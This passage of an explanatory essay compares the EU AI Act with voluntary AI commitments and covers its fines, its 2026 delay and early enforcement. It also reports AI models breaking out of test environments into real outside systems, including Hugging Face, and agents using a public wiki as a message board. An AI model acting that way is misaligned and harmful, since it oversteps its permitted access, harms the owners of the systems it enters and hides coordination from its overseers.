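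The author considers each of these findings weak on its own. Grants can take months to arrange, and introducing a bill that never passes takes Congress little effort. The author also counts Biden's executive order against the distraction argument because it covered bias, fraud and privacy, even though its new reporting duties for developers concerned extreme risks. Overall, the evidence from 2023 suggests that work on present harms kept its funding and audience, but that less of the new oversight governments were setting up addressed those harms.

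### Whether "hypothetical" still fits

Calling loss of control hypothetical was fair in October 2023. Even at Bletchley, delegates considered the AI systems of the time "relatively easily controlled", according to CSIS.

That description no longer holds up well. By September 2026, Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests.

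These break-ins fall far short of human extinction, which is still rightly called "hypothetical". But a company that finds someone else's AI inside its network has a present problem. Buolamwini wanted people to put existing systems first "because they are real", and that reason now applies to some of the failures that worried the Bletchley delegates.

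## How she compared the EU AI Act with voluntary commitments

The companies that agreed at Bletchley Park to let governments test their models were not legally required to do so. Five weeks later, after almost 40 hours of final negotiations, EU lawmakers agreed on the main terms of a law enforced with fines. Heikkilä wrote "It's done. It's over" in her newsletter of December 11, 2023, which introduced her article *Five things you need to know about the EU's new AI Act*.

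In that article, Heikkilä explained why she trusted legislation more than voluntary commitments. She wrote that technology companies can change their ethics policies "at any time" and that layoffs often hit responsible AI teams first. Her example was OpenAI, which began as an "open" research lab and later closed off its research to protect its competitive advantage. She expected the AI Act to change this by making some duties legally binding.

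Heikkilä was right that a company can't drop a legal duty as easily as a policy, but lawmakers can postpone one. In 2026 the EU delayed the Act's rules on high-risk uses by 12 to 16 months. Those rules are the part of the Act closest to the present harms she writes about. The EU kept the duties on developers of the most powerful models on schedule, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August.

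### Her case for binding rules

Heikkilä directly compared the Act with a voluntary commitment only once, on labeling. In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would develop tools, such as watermarks, to show where content came from. The Act would require companies to label deepfakes and design their systems so that software could detect AI-generated media. She called this "a step beyond the voluntary commitments".

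The final law supports her. A company that leaves out the required marking risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Breaking the July promise carried no penalty. The fine gives companies a reason to include watermarks, though it doesn't make them harder to remove.

Heikkilä, writing before lawmakers had a final text, overstated another duty. She wrote that all organizations offering essential services, such as banks and insurers, would have to assess how their AI affects people's fundamental rights. The final law requires this only of certain organizations that use high-risk systems, and only from December 2027, as Uuk (2026) explains in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

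She also had reservations, because the vast majority of AI uses, such as spam filters and the systems that recommend videos or products, would "get a free pass", and AI companies would still have "a lot of wiggle room". The Commission had proposed the law in 2021, before ChatGPT, so lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models late in the process. They argued over which models to include and whether regulation would kill innovation.

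Some of the leeway in the AI Act came from how it defined the models subject to its strictest rules. Those rules apply to models that pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that could spread through society or the economy. The law presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. According to Techzine, the Commission hinted at a press conference that developers should work out for themselves whether their models qualified.

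The final law limits that freedom somewhat. Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building such a model, and the Commission can also add a model to the group on its own initiative. But officials still depend heavily on what companies tell them. In November 2026, several advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties rested on companies' own declarations. According to Uuk, they wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

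### How the Act works

The European Parliament adopted the Act on March 13, 2024. Heikkilä wrote about it again within days in *The AI Act is done. Here's what will (and won't) change* (2024). The Act entered into force that August.

The Act regulates most AI according to its use. It bans some uses, such as scoring people on their social behavior. It allows high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan, if the developer manages the risks, uses good data, documents the system and makes human oversight possible. For other systems, the Act requires only disclosure. Chatbot developers must ensure that people are told they are talking to a machine, and a shop that uses cameras to read customers' emotions must put up a notice.

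General-purpose models have separate rules because their developers can't know every use in advance. Developers of these models must provide technical documentation and have a policy for complying with copyright law, with some exceptions for open-source models. Developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

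One product can fall under several of these rules. Suppose a software company uses OpenAI's model to build a tool that ranks job applicants. OpenAI has to document the model, the software company has to meet the high-risk requirements, and the employer using the tool has duties as well. None of them can satisfy the law by citing another's ethics policy.

The dates in the table come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and include the 2026 changes. For large companies, the maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts.

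| Part of the Act | Example | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bans | Scraping the internet for faces to build a recognition database | February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| New ban | Apps that create sexual deepfakes without consent | December 2, 2026 | €35 million or 7% |
| General-purpose models | Technical documentation | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
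| Models with systemic risk | Reporting serious incidents | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Transparency | Labeling deepfakes | August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk uses | Software that ranks job applicants | December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | AI safety components in surgical robots | August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |

A company with €10 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €700 million for a banned use and €300 million for most other violations. These are maximums, as the compliance site Agent Liability EU stresses, and authorities can set much lower fines. The highest tier is still well above the €20 million or 4 percent in the draft Heikkilä reported on in 2021.

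The Act also lets anyone who has grounds to suspect a violation complain to a national authority. Under Article 85, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, the authority must take complaints into account in its supervision. That could help people like those in Buolamwini's research, who had no comparable way to challenge a faulty facial recognition product. But Article 85 doesn't guarantee them compensation or a decision in their own case.

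### Four policies compared

Heikkilä compared the Act with the promises made to the White House. The table below extends her comparison to the other policies of autumn 2023.

| Policy | Who is bound | To do what | Who enforces it | Which risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code of conduct | Nobody legally; AI developers can choose to follow it | Limit risks and report incidents | Nobody | Broad, from security to harm to society |
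| Executive Order 14110 (revoked 2025) | Federal agencies; developers of the largest models; owners of large computing clusters | Agencies: write guidance and standards. Companies: report to the government | White House and Commerce Department | Bias and fraud for agencies; mainly security for developers |
| Bletchley Declaration | Nobody legally; 28 countries and the EU signed | Cooperate on research and safety policy | Nobody | Both kinds, with joint work on frontier AI |
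| EU AI Act | Developers and users of AI in the EU, including foreign companies that sell there | Avoid banned uses and meet duties that depend on the risk | The Commission and national authorities | Safety, fundamental rights and systemic risk |

What kind of risk AI poses is a separate question from whether to address it through law or voluntary commitments. The EU AI Act's explanatory text on systemic risk mentions help with chemical and biological weapons, and models that escape human control, which were among the main worries at Bletchley. Heikkilä's praise for the Act, read alongside her October newsletter, could suggest that law should deal with present harms and leave existential risk to voluntary promises.

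American states have since passed frontier safety laws too. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A politician who worries mainly about catastrophe can therefore agree with Heikkilä that companies shouldn't be free to change the rules they follow.

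*Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, points out that the Act, though binding, doesn't give outside researchers a right of access to these models. Anyone who wanted to test a closed general-purpose model for bias, as Buolamwini and Gebru tested facial recognition, would still need the company's cooperation or have to use the public version.

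### Objections from rights groups and industry

Rights groups see the biggest gap in policing and national security. The Act bans police from using facial recognition to identify people in public in real time, with exceptions, and it doesn't cover AI used only for national security. In a study quoted by Computer Weekly, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law concluded that lawmakers had put "industry interests, security services and law enforcement bodies" ahead of the rule of law and civic space. It also criticized the weak impact assessments and the limited ways for individuals to seek redress.

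The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement Spotlight Spring 2026* (2026) gives the example of Palantir's Gotham, a data analysis platform already used by Europol, French intelligence and German state police forces. The Act gives no protection when such agencies invoke national security. In Tech Policy Press' *One Year On, EU AI Act Collides with New Political Reality*, a contributor pointed to Austria's use of facial recognition to track climate activists and Hungary's decision to legalize it at Pride marches. These cases seriously weaken the view that the Act protects people from present harms, because governments exempted some of their own most intrusive uses.

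Industry's allies object that the Act demands too much. The US government sent the EU a letter calling a draft code of practice for general-purpose models excessively burdensome, according to the Deccan Herald's *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who wrote an influential report on Europe's competitiveness, urged the EU to suspend the Act's high-risk rules, according to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* The law firm Slaughter and May warned that some companies might delay or withhold features in Europe. It added that others might change their models worldwide to comply, and said Anthropic had already done so.

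Both sides can be right, because a small company selling exam-scoring software may face heavy paperwork while an intelligence agency faces none. Both also complain that the rules are unclear. The Centre for Future Generations, which wants stronger regulation, warned that this and a lack of enforcement staff could make the Act a "paper tiger".

### The 2026 delay

The high-risk rules were due to apply on August 2, 2026. They relied on technical standards that would specify how companies could comply, such as what counts as adequate risk management. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first of these standards, on quality management, only in October 2026, according to *AI Act*, a European Parliament research briefing.

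EU lawmakers responded with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act. It entered into force on July 27, 2026 (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), six days before the original deadline. The explainer *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts the delay at 16 months for uses such as hiring and credit scoring and 12 months for AI in regulated products. A person rejected by a biased hiring tool today can't yet rely on the Act's high-risk requirements, although older discrimination and data protection laws still apply.

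The amendment also made EU law much firmer on one present harm than it was in the deal Heikkilä described. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, including the "nudification" apps listed in the European Commission's *AI Act*. Heikkilä's Lensa avatars were a milder example of the same problem.

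In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) dismissed the changes as "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the high-risk rules are too demanding for companies and that the EU has only delayed the problem. If she is right, the same dispute will recur before December 2027, and another postponement is possible.

The Act was designed mainly around harms to individuals, yet its rules for the most powerful models are enforceable before its rules for hiring, lending and schools, which is awkward for Heikkilä's argument. Missing standards and worries about competitiveness seem to explain the delay to the second set of rules better than concern about existential risk does. The model rules also needed fewer new institutions because a single office in Brussels enforces them.

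### The first months of enforcement

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information, test models, order a developer to reduce risks, impose fines and have a model taken off the European market. It prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", as the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls them, and to use its powers if talking isn't enough.

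Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that they went to more than 30 developers, mostly companies that weren't already in informal contact with the office. A false or misleading answer can itself lead to a fine.

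The office soon faced a harder case involving OpenAI. In July, two of OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. On September 5, OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later, the Commission said OpenAI had filed an incident report.

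The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Cornelißen cites a Next Web article reporting that OpenAI's leaders had known about the Graz incident for weeks before confirming it publicly. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, wouldn't say when the Commission received the official report, so it is unclear whether OpenAI met its legal duty. On September 11, Regnier warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. He also called the Act "fully enforced", which was an exaggeration because the high-risk rules were still more than a year away.

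By late November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Uuk reports that the signatories of the open letter wanted the Commission to follow its questions with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

Staffing may limit how much further the Commission can go. The unit responsible for the most advanced models had 36 people when its powers took effect, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. National authorities, which will handle most high-risk uses, are further behind. Gao found that by March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would serve as their contact point, although this was due the previous August.

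Heikkilä's claim that law is firmer than a promise still holds, but the difference is smaller than her article suggested. OpenAI could abandon its openness on its own, and Trump could end Biden's reporting requirement on his own. The Commission needed the European Parliament and the member states to agree before it could delay the AI Act, and the debate was public. Companies that wanted weaker rules had to persuade lawmakers, who delayed the Act but did not repeal it.

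The Act also relies on voluntary commitments more than her contrast implies. Most developers of the most advanced models have signed a voluntary code of practice, which they can use to show that they meet their legal duties. Those duties apply whether or not they sign. Before the Commission orders a company to reduce a risk, it will usually open a formal dialogue in which the company can offer its own commitments, which the Commission can then make legally binding.
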